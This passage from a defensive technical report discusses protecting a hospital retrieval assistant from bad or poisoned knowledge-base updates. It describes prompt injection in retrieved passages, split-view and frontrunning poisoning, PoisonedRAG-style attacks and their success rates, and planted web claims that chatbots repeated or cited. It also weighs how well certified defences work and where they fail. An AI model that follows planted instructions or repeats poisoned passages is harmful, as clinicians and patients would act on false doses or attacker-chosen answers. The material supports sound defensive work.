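The 97% is encouraging, but it comes from only 30 tasks, all of which contained a conflict, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The agent retrieved 98% of the relevant documents in those tasks, but only 82% in tasks that depended on finding the right clause in a policy. Clinical guidelines are probably more like policies. Hossain and Karmaker tested no model above 35 billion parameters, so the largest current models may well score higher.

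Semnani and colleagues found that many false alarms arose because checkers confused people or things with the same name, treated rounded numbers as contradictions, or compared facts from different periods. The hospital would see similar false alarms if a checker compared adult doses with children's doses, or a drug given by mouth with the same drug given by injection. Their checker was more useful as an assistant to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools.

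Even a real contradiction doesn't show which passage is wrong. A rule that rejected every contradiction would block the corrections that matter most, such as a halved maximum dose. A prompt from Cattan and colleagues (2025), reproduced in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026), distinguishes between conflicts due to outdated information, conflicts due to misinformation, and complementary answers that can all be correct. Software can suggest which kind it has found, but the detector in *ConflictRAG* classified only 74.3% of cases correctly, and 65.7% on the ambiguous questions. A person should therefore review each flagged passage and remove the old passage, reject the new one, or keep both and state when each applies.

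### Instructions to the model

A passage can contain text addressed to the language model, such as an order to recommend a particular product. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that prompt injection can make a model ignore its constraints and follow instructions in the text it retrieves.

Software can first remove anything a human reader wouldn't see, such as white letters on a white background, invisible characters and comments in the file. This is worth doing anyway, because the clinician who approves a passage then reads the same words as the model. A search for known phrases catches crude attempts, and a separate language model can check the rest.

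That judgement is difficult for clinical text, which consists largely of instructions. "Stop the infusion and ignore the earlier dosing schedule" may be a legitimate order to a nurse. The screening model also has to read the suspicious text, which may influence it too. Planted instructions are even rarer than contradictions. If one passage in 2,000 contains one and the screener wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff will get about 20 false alarms for at most one real case. A pass is weak evidence of safety, so the assistant should also be unable to send messages or change records in response to instructions in a passage. This check won't catch a passage that states a false dose, because such a passage contains no instruction.

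### Sorting by risk

A clinician would need about 67 hours to read all 2,000 passages at two minutes each, so the hospital needs a rule for which ones get a human reader. Zhou sorts the risks of language-model features into six categories: factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability under change, and misuse. Zhou includes instability partly because new documents can alter a system's behaviour without any change to its code, so a review process triggered only by software changes would miss them.

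Under these categories, a guideline passage goes to a clinician if the change affects a dose, a unit, a drug name, an age limit or a warning, includes details about a patient, or introduces a subject that the assistant isn't supposed to cover. Deletions that remove a warning also go to a clinician, as does any passage that enters an unusually large share of the top-ten lists in the replay of logged questions.

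A spelling correction can enter the knowledge base directly if the software can confirm that it is one. The number of letters changed is a poor guide. Changing "hypertension" to "hypotension" takes a couple of letters and reverses the meaning, and changing "mg" to "mcg" adds one letter and divides the dose by a thousand. The submitter's description is also unreliable, since anyone can write "fixed typo". A safer rule is to count a change as a spelling correction only if the old word isn't in the dictionary, the new one is, and neither looks like a drug name.

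If a clinician must read 300 of the 2,000 passages, the reading takes ten hours. The other 1,700 enter after automatic checks alone, and the hospital should know how many of those are wrong.

### Reading a sample

Reading a random sample is the usual way to find out. Suppose that b of N passages are bad and someone reads n of them at random. The chance that the sample contains none of the bad ones is approximately

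(1 − n/N)ᵇ

For the whole monthly update, N is 2,000. If five passages are bad and someone reads 100, the chance of missing all five is about 0.95⁵, or 77%, so the chance of finding at least one is about 23%.

| Bad passages among 2,000 | Chance that 100 random passages include one | Passages to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,900 |
| 5 | 23% | about 900 |
| 20 | 64% | about 280 |
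| 50 | 93% | about 115 |

If an update contains five bad passages, a reader has to read about 45% of it, which takes 30 hours, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Even then, the reader will probably find only two or three of the five.

The table's figures also depend on the reader recognising every bad passage. If they notice only 80% of them, the 23% falls to about 18%. If they read 100 passages and find nothing wrong, the 2,000 could still include nearly 60 bad ones, at 95% confidence.

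A sample is much better at catching a fault that affects many passages, such as a converter that garbles every table. These faults often cluster in a few documents, so spreading the sample across documents makes it more likely to include an affected one. One bad table is a good reason to read all the others from the same source. Sorting by risk is better for catching a small number of serious errors. If four of the five bad passages concern doses, they will be among the 300 that a clinician reads anyway.

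Many accidental errors are in passages that hardly anyone retrieves, but an attacker needs only one passage, can write it to match a particular question, and can try to make it look like a low-risk change. If the hospital always reads the first 100 passages of the month, the attacker can submit later. Choosing the sample at random after submissions close prevents this, but a single planted passage among the 2,000 still has a 95% chance of being left out of a sample of 100. An attacker who plants one every month for ten months has about a 60% chance that none of them is sampled.

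### Partial review on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has used partial review for years. On English pages with "pending changes" protection, readers who aren't logged in don't see edits by new or unregistered users until a reviewer accepts them. Edits by established accounts normally appear at once. The protection covers a small fraction of articles, mostly those with a history of vandalism or other bad edits. The German edition applies a similar system to nearly all its articles.

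Unlike the hospital's rule, which sorts changes by content, this sorts them by author and page. It saves a great deal of reading, but nobody reviews an established user's edits, even when the user makes a mistake or someone has stolen the account. Reviewers mainly look for vandalism, copied text and harmful claims about living people. They don't have to verify each fact, so acceptance means roughly that an edit isn't obviously bad.

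The review also depends on volunteers having time, and edits to the German edition have sometimes waited weeks. On an English page, an unreviewed edit can delay later edits by established users, because accepting the newest version means accepting everything before it. If a hospital queued its changes this way, a doubtful paragraph about parking could delay an urgent dose correction, so the hospital would need a way to approve the correction separately.

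### Pages that change after the check

All these checks apply only to the text that someone examined. If the hospital approves a web page but stores only its address, the page can change before the assistant reads it.

The NSA guidance describes two attacks of this kind, both from 2023 research by Carlini and colleagues on training datasets. In split-view poisoning, an attacker buys expired domains from a dataset's list of web addresses and puts up different content. An attacker could often buy enough domains to poison a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. The remedy is to publish a hash of each page and discard any download that doesn't match.

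In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before a scheduled snapshot. Wikipedia publishes snapshots twice a month at known times, so a bad edit can get in before anyone reverts it. The analysis found that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies recommend randomising the order in which pages are copied, or freezing edits long enough for people to review them before release. They add that both depend on curators who can recognise a malicious edit.

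A source can change after the hospital checks it, so the hospital can store the text it checked and answer only from that copy. If it imports a shared wiki, it can take only versions that have gone unchanged for a week, which gives the wiki's editors time to revert vandalism. But safety warnings would then also arrive a week late, so the hospital would need a faster route for warnings from the regulator. If the hash of an ordinary web page changes, the cause might be tampering or a routine revision, and the new text has to go through the checks again either way.

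### Live search

Live web search has no admission step, so anyone who can publish a page can add to what the assistant reads.

In February 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. According to the copy of his account on SoylentNews, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools repeated the claim to people who asked. The News' *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* reports that this took less than 24 hours and that the tools cited the fake article as evidence. Google told Germain that its ranking systems keep results "99% spam-free", but one page was enough to get this claim repeated. Google later extended its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers, but testers could still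 plant invented facts, according to 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути*.

Germain's subject was easy, since presumably nobody else had written about it. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week, but the researchers' attempts on other topics mostly failed. This fits the way cut-offs vary between subjects. A hospital assistant with web access would be more exposed to false claims about a rare antidote than about sepsis.

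For pages collected from the open web, the NSA guidance suggests trusting only what appears on many different sites. That would have stopped Germain's article, but it fails when sites copy one another. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), the search consultant Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity, an AI search service, for news and getting details of a Google update that never happened. Both of its citations were machine-written posts on marketing agencies' blogs. The story then spread to several more sites, and each copy made it look better supported.

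Commercial fraud also gets through. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a study in which the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Only 9% of the answers that showed a risky site included a warning against it.

Xu and colleagues propose filtering live results, which allows quick checks such as a list of permitted domains, but no clinician reads the pages before the assistant uses them. The hospital could instead collect pages from the regulator every night, run the full set of checks on them and let the assistant search only the stored copies. The assistant would miss anything the regulator published since the last collection, but the hospital would know what it was reading.

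## Poisoned passages and proven limits on their effect

Some bad passages will get through any set of admission checks, and an attacker can write one specifically to pass them. A poisoned passage is one that an attacker places in the knowledge base to make the system give an answer the attacker has chosen. The operator can try to detect it when the retriever returns it, or can combine the retrieved passages using a rule that prevents a few bad ones from determining the answer. Such a rule can have a certified limit, which is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, changing a given number of passages can't alter an answer by more than a stated amount.

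### What an attacker needs

The attacker only needs a way to get text into the knowledge base, not access to the model. This could be an account on a wiki that the hospital imports, a job at a company that supplies its documents or, if the assistant searches the web, a website. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess et al., 2025) gives two conditions for a successful attack. The retriever has to return the planted passage for the question the attacker cares about, and the passage then has to change what the model writes.

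Some attackers want a system to refuse to answer rather than give a false answer. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack that uses a single "blocker" document to cause such a refusal for a particular question. Attackers can also target the notes that an AI agent keeps about its past work.

### How often a few passages were enough

The best-known attack is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2024. They added five passages per target question to collections of millions of documents, and the model gave the answer they had chosen about 90% of the time. One collection holds about 2.7 million documents, or roughly 536,000 for each of the five passages. A large collection offers little protection because a planted passage competes only with the passages that score highest for the same question.

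*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) repeated the attack on three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. It succeeded on 61% to 94% of questions, depending on the dataset. There were only 50 clean passages to search for each question, so these figures don't show how well the attack would work in a large collection.

A single poisoned passage can be enough to corrupt a model's answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) put one bad passage among ten. When it stated something false, the attack succeeded on 14% to 86% of questions, depending on the model and task. When it contained instructions to the model, the attack succeeded on 66% to 100%. The models date from 2023, and a current one may be better at detecting that one passage disagrees with the other nine.

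Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, measured only whether planted documents get retrieved. They took 623 scientific and medical questions and planted five documents for each, equal to 0.10% of one collection and 0.14% of the other. At least one of the five reached the top ten for 82% to 100% of the questions, depending on the collection and the search method. When the search combined keywords and meaning, planting just one document per question put it in the top ten for 89% of the questions in one collection and all of them in the other. The simulated attacker knew the exact wording of each question, which a real attacker would have to guess.

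### Why tests on other questions miss the attack

A planted passage may affect only one question and its rephrasings, which is all an attacker needs. Even when a replay of 3,000 logged questions finds none affected, the upper bound from the rule of three is still 20 affected questions a month.

Suppose staff ask about the maximum dose of the target drug three times a month. A random test set of 500 questions has about a 7% chance of including that question. If it does, the wrong answer lowers the measured accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice. The other 499 results provide no evidence about the target question, because the planted passage never entered their prompts.

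Questions that staff write from the new passages are much more likely to cover the attacker's target. But the grader needs a separate source for the correct dose, because the assistant's answer will match the passage it came from.

### Detection and reranking

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that examines the retrieved passages before the model answers. It measures how strongly each word pushes the model towards giving an answer, and raises an alert if the same influential words recur in several passages. In a balanced setting, it caught 88% of poisoned sets of passages and wrongly flagged 13% of clean ones.

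If ten of the hospital's 20,000 monthly questions retrieved poisoned passages, a detector with those rates would catch about nine and raise some 2,600 false alarms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend the detector only as a first screen. It looks for passages that work together, so it isn't designed to catch a single planted passage. Clean passages can also agree with each other and trigger false alarms. The false alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 sets in which at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. A hospital that adds several passages with the same new dose could set off the same alarm.

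Reranking methods try to push planted passages out of the top of the list. ProGRank makes small random changes to each passage and to the embedding model's computation, then lowers the rank of passages whose scores respond erratically. Yin and colleagues compared it with three other defences:

| Defence | Attack succeeds | Answer is correct under attack | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68–88% | 1–17% | not given |
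| GRADA | 3–9% | 29–57% | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 1–12% | 17–28% | 14.6 |
| RAGuard | 30–38% | 35–45% | 118.2 |
| ProGRank | 0–3% | 38–45% | 4.7 |

The ranges cover three datasets, with results averaged over three attacks. Even when the attacks almost never succeeded, ProGRank still failed to give the correct answer more than half the time. Without any attack, ProGRank lowered the answer score on one dataset from 0.440 to 0.304, lowered it slightly on another and raised it on the third. Any such drop would apply across all questions, including the great majority that nobody has attacked.

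Yin and colleagues also tested ProGRank against attackers who knew how it works and tried to evade it. The attackers' average success rate was still only 1.6% to 4.9%. This result covers only the evasions they tried, and Yin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. Xiang and colleagues point out that stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that did well in such tests.

Simpler measures did worse in the experiments by Sung and colleagues. Reranking for variety did not change the share of questions with a planted document in the top ten. A strict filter removed all the planted documents, but in one collection it also halved ranking quality on clean data, from 0.267 to 0.134 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. In the other collection, the filter lowered quality only slightly, so an operator has to measure the loss on its own documents.

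### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, doesn't try to identify the bad passages. It works in three steps:

1. The retriever returns ten passages as usual.
2. The model answers the question ten times. Each time it reads only one passage, and it replies "I don't know" if that passage doesn't help.
3. A fixed rule combines the ten answers into one.

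Here a bad passage can corrupt only the answer written from it, whereas in an ordinary prompt it can also influence how the model reads the other nine. The rule in step 3 therefore has to tolerate only as many bad answers as there are bad passages.

The simplest rule is a majority vote, which suits questions with a fixed set of possible answers. Suppose seven passages support answer A, one supports B, and two give no answer. If an attacker corrupts two passages, at worst two votes move from A to B, and A still wins 5 to 3. If the attacker corrupts three, the vote can become 4 to 4, and the outcome then depends on how the system breaks ties.

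In general, let A have a votes, let its strongest rival have b, and let c be the number of corrupted passages. In the worst case, A ends up with a − c votes and the rival with b + c. A is certain to win if a − c > b + c, which is the same as

a − b > 2c

The lead must therefore exceed twice the number of corrupted passages. A lead of six is enough for two corrupted passages, since 6 > 4, but not for three.

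This condition covers edits, where the attacker can change whichever passages do the most damage. An attacker who can only add passages is weaker, because the new ones push out only the lowest-ranked passages on the list. For this attacker, Xiang and colleagues therefore remove the bottom c passages and require a lead of more than c among the rest. Suppose only the top two passages discuss a rare antidote and both support answer A. The lead of two isn't enough to certify A against one edit. But one added passage would push out a passage that had no vote, so even if the new passage supported another answer, A would still win 2 to 1.

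The edit condition also works in reverse. If A leads by more than 2c on the list that the assistant sees today, A would also have won before anyone changed c of those passages. The hospital can therefore check the margin on a live question without knowing whether the list is clean. The same reasoning applies to ordinary updates, so if the replay shows that an update changes one passage on a list where the vote was 7 to 1, the winner stays the same whatever the new passage says. The reasoning requires the model to give the same answer each time it reads the same passage, so Xiang and colleagues switch off randomness in its choice of words.

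### Longer answers, accuracy and cost

Votes are hard to count when answers are free text, because "5 mg" and "The maximum is 5 mg daily" give the same answer in different strings. RobustRAG addresses this problem in two ways.

The keyword method extracts the important words from each of the ten answers and counts each word at most once per answer. It keeps the words that appear in enough answers, and the model writes a final answer from them without seeing the passages. Suppose a word must appear in three answers to be kept, and an attacker has added one bad passage. Words that appear in at least three honest answers are kept regardless, and words that appear in one or none can't reach three, so the attacker controls only the words that appear in exactly two honest answers. To certify an answer, the software tries every combination of those words, has the model write an answer for each,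 and checks that all the answers are correct. Fifteen such words make 32,768 combinations, and if there are more than fifteen, the software stops and counts the question as uncertified.

In the decoding method, the model produces a separate set of probabilities for each next word from each passage, and the software adds them up. A poisoned passage can add at most 1 to the total for any word. If the unpoisoned passages give "5" a total of 5.2 and "50" a total of 1.1, one poisoned passage can't make "50" overtake "5". When the top two totals are close, the software can use the word that the model would have chosen without any passages.

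Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which the answer is correct and provably stays correct whatever the attacker writes. These are some of the results for one bad passage added to a list of ten:

| Task and model | Usual method, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, Llama 2 | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 80% | 76% | 70% |
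| Short answers on recent news, Mistral with keywords | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Short answers from Natural Questions, Llama 2 with decoding | 57% | 53% | 36% |

The usual method has a certified accuracy of zero, because one poisoned passage can always take over the prompt. RobustRAG reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly in these tests. Its guarantee covered multiple-choice questions well but only 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, and most of the hospital's questions are probably more like the short-answer ones. The tests used only 100 questions from each dataset, so the percentages could be off by nearly ten points either way.

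Certified accuracy falls when the attacker can edit passages instead of adding them. It fell from 71% to 59% for multiple choice with Mistral, and from 29% to 13% for Natural Questions with decoding. It also falls as the number of bad passages rises. For multiple choice it was still above 50% with three bad passages out of ten, but no method of this kind can certify anything with five out of ten.

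PoisonedRAG used five poisoned passages per question. In the experiments by Sung and colleagues, an average of 3.6 to 5 of the five planted documents reached the top ten, which would leave most or all answers uncertified. Xiang and colleagues argue that web search will usually return few poisoned passages, because an attacker can't easily take over most of the top results. With a cap of two passages per source, an attacker who controls only one source can't overturn a vote of 7 to 1.

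RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question as the usual method. It makes ten calls to the model instead of one, but each call includes a single passage, and the calls can run in parallel. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider this too demanding for many live systems. They also object that the method needs many passages that each contain the full answer. A question about a dose for a patient with kidney disease may need one passage for the normal dose and another for the reduction. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but they tested only questions that a single passage can answer.

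### ReliabilityRAG, RAGPart and PRA-RAG

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also begins with one answer per passage, but it uses those answers to decide which passages to keep. A small model estimates the probability that each pair of answers contradict each other. If the probability is above 0.5, the software links the two passages. It then looks for the largest set of passages with no links between them, taking search ranks into account when choosing among sets. The language model answers from the whole set, so it can combine information from several passages, which a vote can't do.

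The reasoning behind a guarantee is similar to the vote's. If the honest answers all agree, outnumber the planted ones and contradict every one of them, then the largest consistent set contains only honest passages. But if the contradiction test misses a conflict between a planted answer and the honest ones, the planted passage joins the set and enters the final prompt. For ten passages, the method needs an answer from each, 45 pairwise comparisons and, if the search is exhaustive, a check of 1,024 possible sets. For thirty passages, there are more than a billion possible sets.

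RAGPart, one of the two defences from Pathmanathan and colleagues, works earlier, in the retriever. It splits each document into fragments, turns each fragment into a vector, and averages the vectors in different combinations. With three fragments taken two at a time, every document gets three averaged vectors, one in each of three indexes. RAGPart searches all three indexes and returns the documents that appear most often in the results. If an attacker has inserted a short piece of text to raise a document's score, averaging it with clean fragments dilutes its effect. This doesn't work on a document that is false from beginning to end, because it has no clean fragments.

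RAGPart needs no extra calls to the language model, but the hospital's 40,000 passages would need 120,000 vectors. Its proof is also much weaker than RobustRAG's. The voting guarantee it builds on holds only if the search returns a single document. When the search returns ten, a planted document can come eighth in every index, winning none of the votes, and still be among the documents that appear most often. Pathmanathan and colleagues say that returning only one document would restore the guarantee but could make the system much less useful. They prove instead that RAGPart does better than a simpler way of combining fragments, so it has no certified accuracy to compare with RobustRAG's.

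PRA-RAG, the method from Tan and colleagues, works with groups of retrieved passages, such as the 45 possible pairs among ten passages. It joins the two vectors of each pair into one longer vector and finds the pair at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the pairs. The model then receives a weighted average of that pair's two vectors.

The method works only if more than half of the groups contain no bad passages. If two of ten passages are bad, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, which is enough, but a third bad passage leaves only 21. Larger groups lower the number of bad passages the method can withstand. With groups of three, two bad passages are already too many, because only 56 of the 120 possible groups are clean.

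The proof shows that an attack can move the combined vector only a limited distance. In the practical version, this limit is three times the radius of a ball that the software enlarges to allow for the bad passages. Distance is measured as an angle, which can't exceed 180 degrees, so the limit is meaningless when the radius is 60 degrees or more. Even a small limit doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay the same, since sentences about 5 mg and 50 mg may have very similar vectors. Tan and colleagues say that the method doesn't need clean and poisoned passages to be clearly separated, but a later step in their argument assumes that they are.

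PRA-RAG reports 71% accuracy and 1% attack success on one dataset with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned. Both figures were measured against particular attacks, so the 71% is not comparable to RobustRAG's certified 71% for multiple choice, which holds against every possible text in one added passage. PRA-RAG should need less computation, since it avoids RobustRAG's repeated calls to the language model.

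### Limiting the change in probability

A vote either certifies an answer or does not, while differential privacy gives a more gradual limit. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a database. It makes each output nearly as likely with any one record as without it. Applied to a knowledge base, it limits how much one passage can change the probability of each possible answer.

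The strength of the limit depends on a parameter, usually written ε. Changing one passage can multiply or divide the probability of any answer by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. For c passages the factor is

e^(c × ε)

With ε = 0.5, one passage can multiply a probability by at most 1.65, and four passages by at most e², or about 7.4. If the assistant had a 1% chance of giving a dangerous dose before the attack, four planted passages could raise it to at most 7.4%. A 10% chance could rise to at most 74%, and the limit does not prevent a chance of about 14% or more from rising to 100%.

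To get this guarantee, the system must choose its answers partly at random. One standard method gives each answer a weight of e^(ε × votes / 2) and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. With ε = 0.5 and a vote of 7 to 1 between two possible answers, it picks the minority answer 18% of the time even when nobody has attacked the system. If two votes switch sides, that probability rises to 38%. This is an increase by a factor of about 2.1, within the limit of 2.7 for two passages. Raising ε to 1.5 cuts the 18% to about 1%, but four poisoned passages can then multiply an answer's probability by up to 403.

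A hospital wouldn't accept an 18% chance of the minority dose in exchange for a guarantee. The method makes more sense where many answers are acceptable, such as suggestions for further reading. The parameter ε also has to cover the whole answer. If the system draws each word separately with ε = 0.5, the total ε per passage for a 20-word answer is 10, and a single passage could multiply the answer's probability by more than 22,000.

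### A ceiling on average risk

C-RAG, a method that Kang and colleagues published in 2024, gives a statistical ceiling on how often a retrieval system goes wrong. The operator tests the system on a random sample of questions, scores the risk of each answer from 0 to 1, and adds a margin for the luck of the sample. C-RAG uses a tighter formula, but a simple version is

ceiling = average risk in the test + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

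Here n is the number of test questions and δ is the accepted chance that the ceiling is too low. If 4% of 1,000 answers are wrong and δ is 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the ceiling is 7.9%. With 3,000 questions, the ceiling would be about 6.2%.

This treats the system as a whole, so it works with any model and any way of combining passages. But it limits only the average risk across questions. If staff ask 20,000 questions and an attacker corrupts the answer to one that they ask three times, the average risk rises by only 0.015 percentage points, so the limit can still hold when all three answers are wrong.

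Like the rule of three, the ceiling depends on the test data resembling later use. Each update to the knowledge base also changes the system that the hospital tested. Kang and colleagues provide a looser ceiling for conditions that have shifted by a limited amount, but the operator has to know that amount. The hospital can also rerun the test after an update, which requires grading another sample of answers.

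### When the new passage is right

The certified vote has a serious drawback for anyone who updates a knowledge base in order to change its answers. The objection goes as follows:

1. A certified answer stays the same when up to c passages change, whatever the new text says.
2. "Whatever the new text says" includes text that is true.
3. The vote counts answers and has no information about which passages are correct.
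4. A correction often starts with one document, while the older documents still repeat the old fact.

The vote therefore blocks a few correct passages just as reliably as a few poisoned ones. Suppose all ten retrieved passages give a drug's maximum dose as 10 mg, each from a different guideline. New evidence then leads one publisher to lower the dose to 5 mg, but the assistant keeps answering 10 mg by nine votes to one. The original unanimous vote gave 10 mg the strongest possible certificate, and it also makes that answer the hardest to correct, because five of the ten guidelines must change just to produce a tie.

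The first two premises follow from the definition of a certificate, so the replies have to address the third or the fourth, either by giving the rule more information or by removing the old documents.

**Trust weights.** The hospital could count a passage from its own guideline committee as ten votes, so the revised guideline wins 10 to 9. The proof then has to count weight instead of passages, and the lead must exceed twice the weight an attacker could control. An attacker who gets a single passage accepted as the committee's controls a weight of ten, so the lead would have to exceed 20, and here it is only one. The certificate therefore assumes that nobody can forge or steal the committee's signature.

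If the system trusts the newest passage, an attacker can decide the answer with a single falsely dated passage. Xiang and colleagues ignore dates and search ranks because attackers can manipulate both, and Tan and colleagues describe an attack that exploits a model's preference for the latest information. The date on which the hospital's committee signed the document is safer to use than a date in the text. Even a genuine date can mislead, since a leaflet from last week may repeat the old dose.

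**Removing superseded documents.** If the update that adds the revised guideline also removes the nine old dosing passages, the assistant will answer 5 mg. But the vote would then be 1 to 0, which is too narrow to certify the answer against even one bad passage. Three agreeing passages would be enough to certify it against one edit, and five would be enough for two. Until other publishers revise their guidelines, the corrected answer depends entirely on the checks at entry. The power to remove documents is also dangerous, because someone who can mark nine passages as superseded can take away nine votes at once. The hospital should therefore review these deletions as carefully as new doses.

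For the hospital, removal is usually the best of the three, because its staff know which documents are in force and can check the few that change a dose. A certified vote is more useful for material that outsiders can write, where nobody can track which pages are out of date. The hospital could still run the vote on its own guidelines as a warning. If a newly signed passage is outvoted nine to one, a pharmacist should look at the other nine passages before the update goes live.

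## Measuring whether an update changed the answers

A certified vote protects an answer only when its lead is large enough, and it works poorly for long answers. For most updates, the hospital therefore has to run the assistant before and after the change and compare the results. The usual comparison is accuracy on a fixed set of test questions, but the assistant's behavior can change even when accuracy doesn't fall.

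Suppose the assistant gets 400 of 500 test questions right before an update and 400 right after it, so accuracy is 80% both times. The results could break down like this:

| Before the update | After the update | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 375 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer | 45 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer | 30 |

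The assistant now gives a different answer to at least 80 questions, but its accuracy is unchanged. It gets 25 questions wrong that it used to get right and 25 right that it used to get wrong, and another 30 changed from one wrong answer to another. Those 30 changes could still be serious, because the test counts both answers as wrong even if the assistant used to reply "I don't know" to a question about a dose and now gives ten times the safe amount.

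Such cancellation is common. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a language model and a compressed version of it, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The share of questions that changed between right and wrong was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Compression changes the weights, whereas a knowledge base update changes the documents, so the factor of five may not carry over, but gains and losses cancel in the same way.

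### Asking each question twice

Comparing each old answer with the new one avoids this problem, but some answers would have differed even without an update. Ning and co-author Xueqi Li propose a method that measures this background variation and subtracts it. They call it the Snapshot Compatibility Audit, and it works as follows:

1. The operator picks the questions without looking at how the system answers them, and keeps the model, prompt and search settings fixed.
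2. The system answers each question twice from the old snapshot and twice from the new one, in separate sessions.
3. The operator compares the two old answers with each other and the two new answers with each other. The average of these two results is the agreement within snapshots.
4. The operator compares each old answer with each new one, which makes four pairs. The average is the agreement across snapshots.
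5. Excess answer churn is the agreement within snapshots minus the agreement across them, averaged over all questions.

Let k(x, y) be 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. With old answers a₁ and a₂ and new answers b₁ and b₂, the score for one question is:

within = [ k(a₁, a₂) + k(b₁, b₂) ] / 2

across = [ k(a₁, b₁) + k(a₁, b₂) + k(a₂, b₁) + k(a₂, b₂) ] / 4

excess = within − across

Take a question about a drug's maximum dose. If the assistant answers 10 mg twice from the old snapshot and 5 mg twice from the new one, both pairs within snapshots agree and none of the four pairs across them do, so the excess is 1 − 0 = 1. Other results give other scores:

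| Old answers | New answers | Within | Across | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg, 10 mg | 5 mg, 5 mg | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 mg, 10 mg | 10 mg, 10 mg | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 mg, 10 mg | 10 mg, 5 mg | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 mg, 5 mg | 10 mg, 5 mg | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The operator has to keep negative scores, like the one in the last row, because they offset positive scores that arise by chance. If both snapshots answer 10 mg half the time and 5 mg the other half, nothing has changed. Yet one time in eight, chance alone will produce two identical old answers and two new ones that contradict them, for a score of 1. One time in four, it will produce the last row. Over many samples the scores average to zero, but rounding the negative ones up to zero would make the average positive and falsely indicate churn.

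Two answers per snapshot are too few to judge a single question. In the third row, the score is 0 even though the new snapshot may give 5 mg half the time. Over many such questions, a quarter would score 1 because both new answers would be 5 mg, and the average would be 0.25. The audit is therefore reliable only as an average over many questions.

### What happened when a web collection grew

Ning and Li tested the method on the growing web collection described earlier, using 400 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of anonymised search queries. They compared a snapshot containing one of the collection's seven parts, called shards, with a snapshot containing all seven. The answering model, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, received the top eight documents for each question. Another model call judged which answers meant the same thing, with no information about which snapshot they came from. Ning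 and Li registered the design and success criteria beforehand.

Answers from different snapshots disagreed in meaning 21.1% of the time, and answers from the same snapshot disagreed 10.9% of the time. The difference, excess answer churn, was 10.25 percentage points. Without subtracting the same-snapshot rate, the effect of the update would have looked about twice as large. Comparing exact wording would have been worse, because 81.2% of answers differed across snapshots and 74.8% differed within the same snapshot.

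They also ran a smaller test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and repeated part of the main test with a larger model, V4-Pro:

| Test | Excess churn, in points (95% interval) | Change in accuracy, in points | Stable flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, V4-Flash | 10.25 (7.2 to 13.4) | −1.50 | 40 of 400 |
| TriviaQA, V4-Flash | 2.1 (0.1 to 4.5) | +1.25 | 5 of 200 |
| Natural Questions, V4-Pro | 8.75 (4.0 to 14.3) | +3.00 | 6 of 100 |

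A stable flip is a question that scores the full 1 because its two old answers agree, its two new answers agree, and neither old answer agrees with either new one. In the main test, the 40 stable flips account for 10.00 of the 10.25 points. A few of them may be due to chance, since a third answer might not match the first two.

More answers changed in the main test than the accuracy figures show. Each question gave two before-and-after pairs, for 800 in total. In 46 pairs the answer stopped matching the reference, and in 34 it started to, so accuracy fell by 1.5 points. In another 155, neither answer matched, but the two meant different things. This comparison probably overstates how much a good accuracy test would miss. Ning and Li counted an answer as correct only if the whole string matched a reference after tidying, so a full sentence containing the right name failed. Accuracy was about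 15% with all seven shards, and none of the four answers matched in 35 of the 40 stable flips. More lenient grading would have detected some of those flips.

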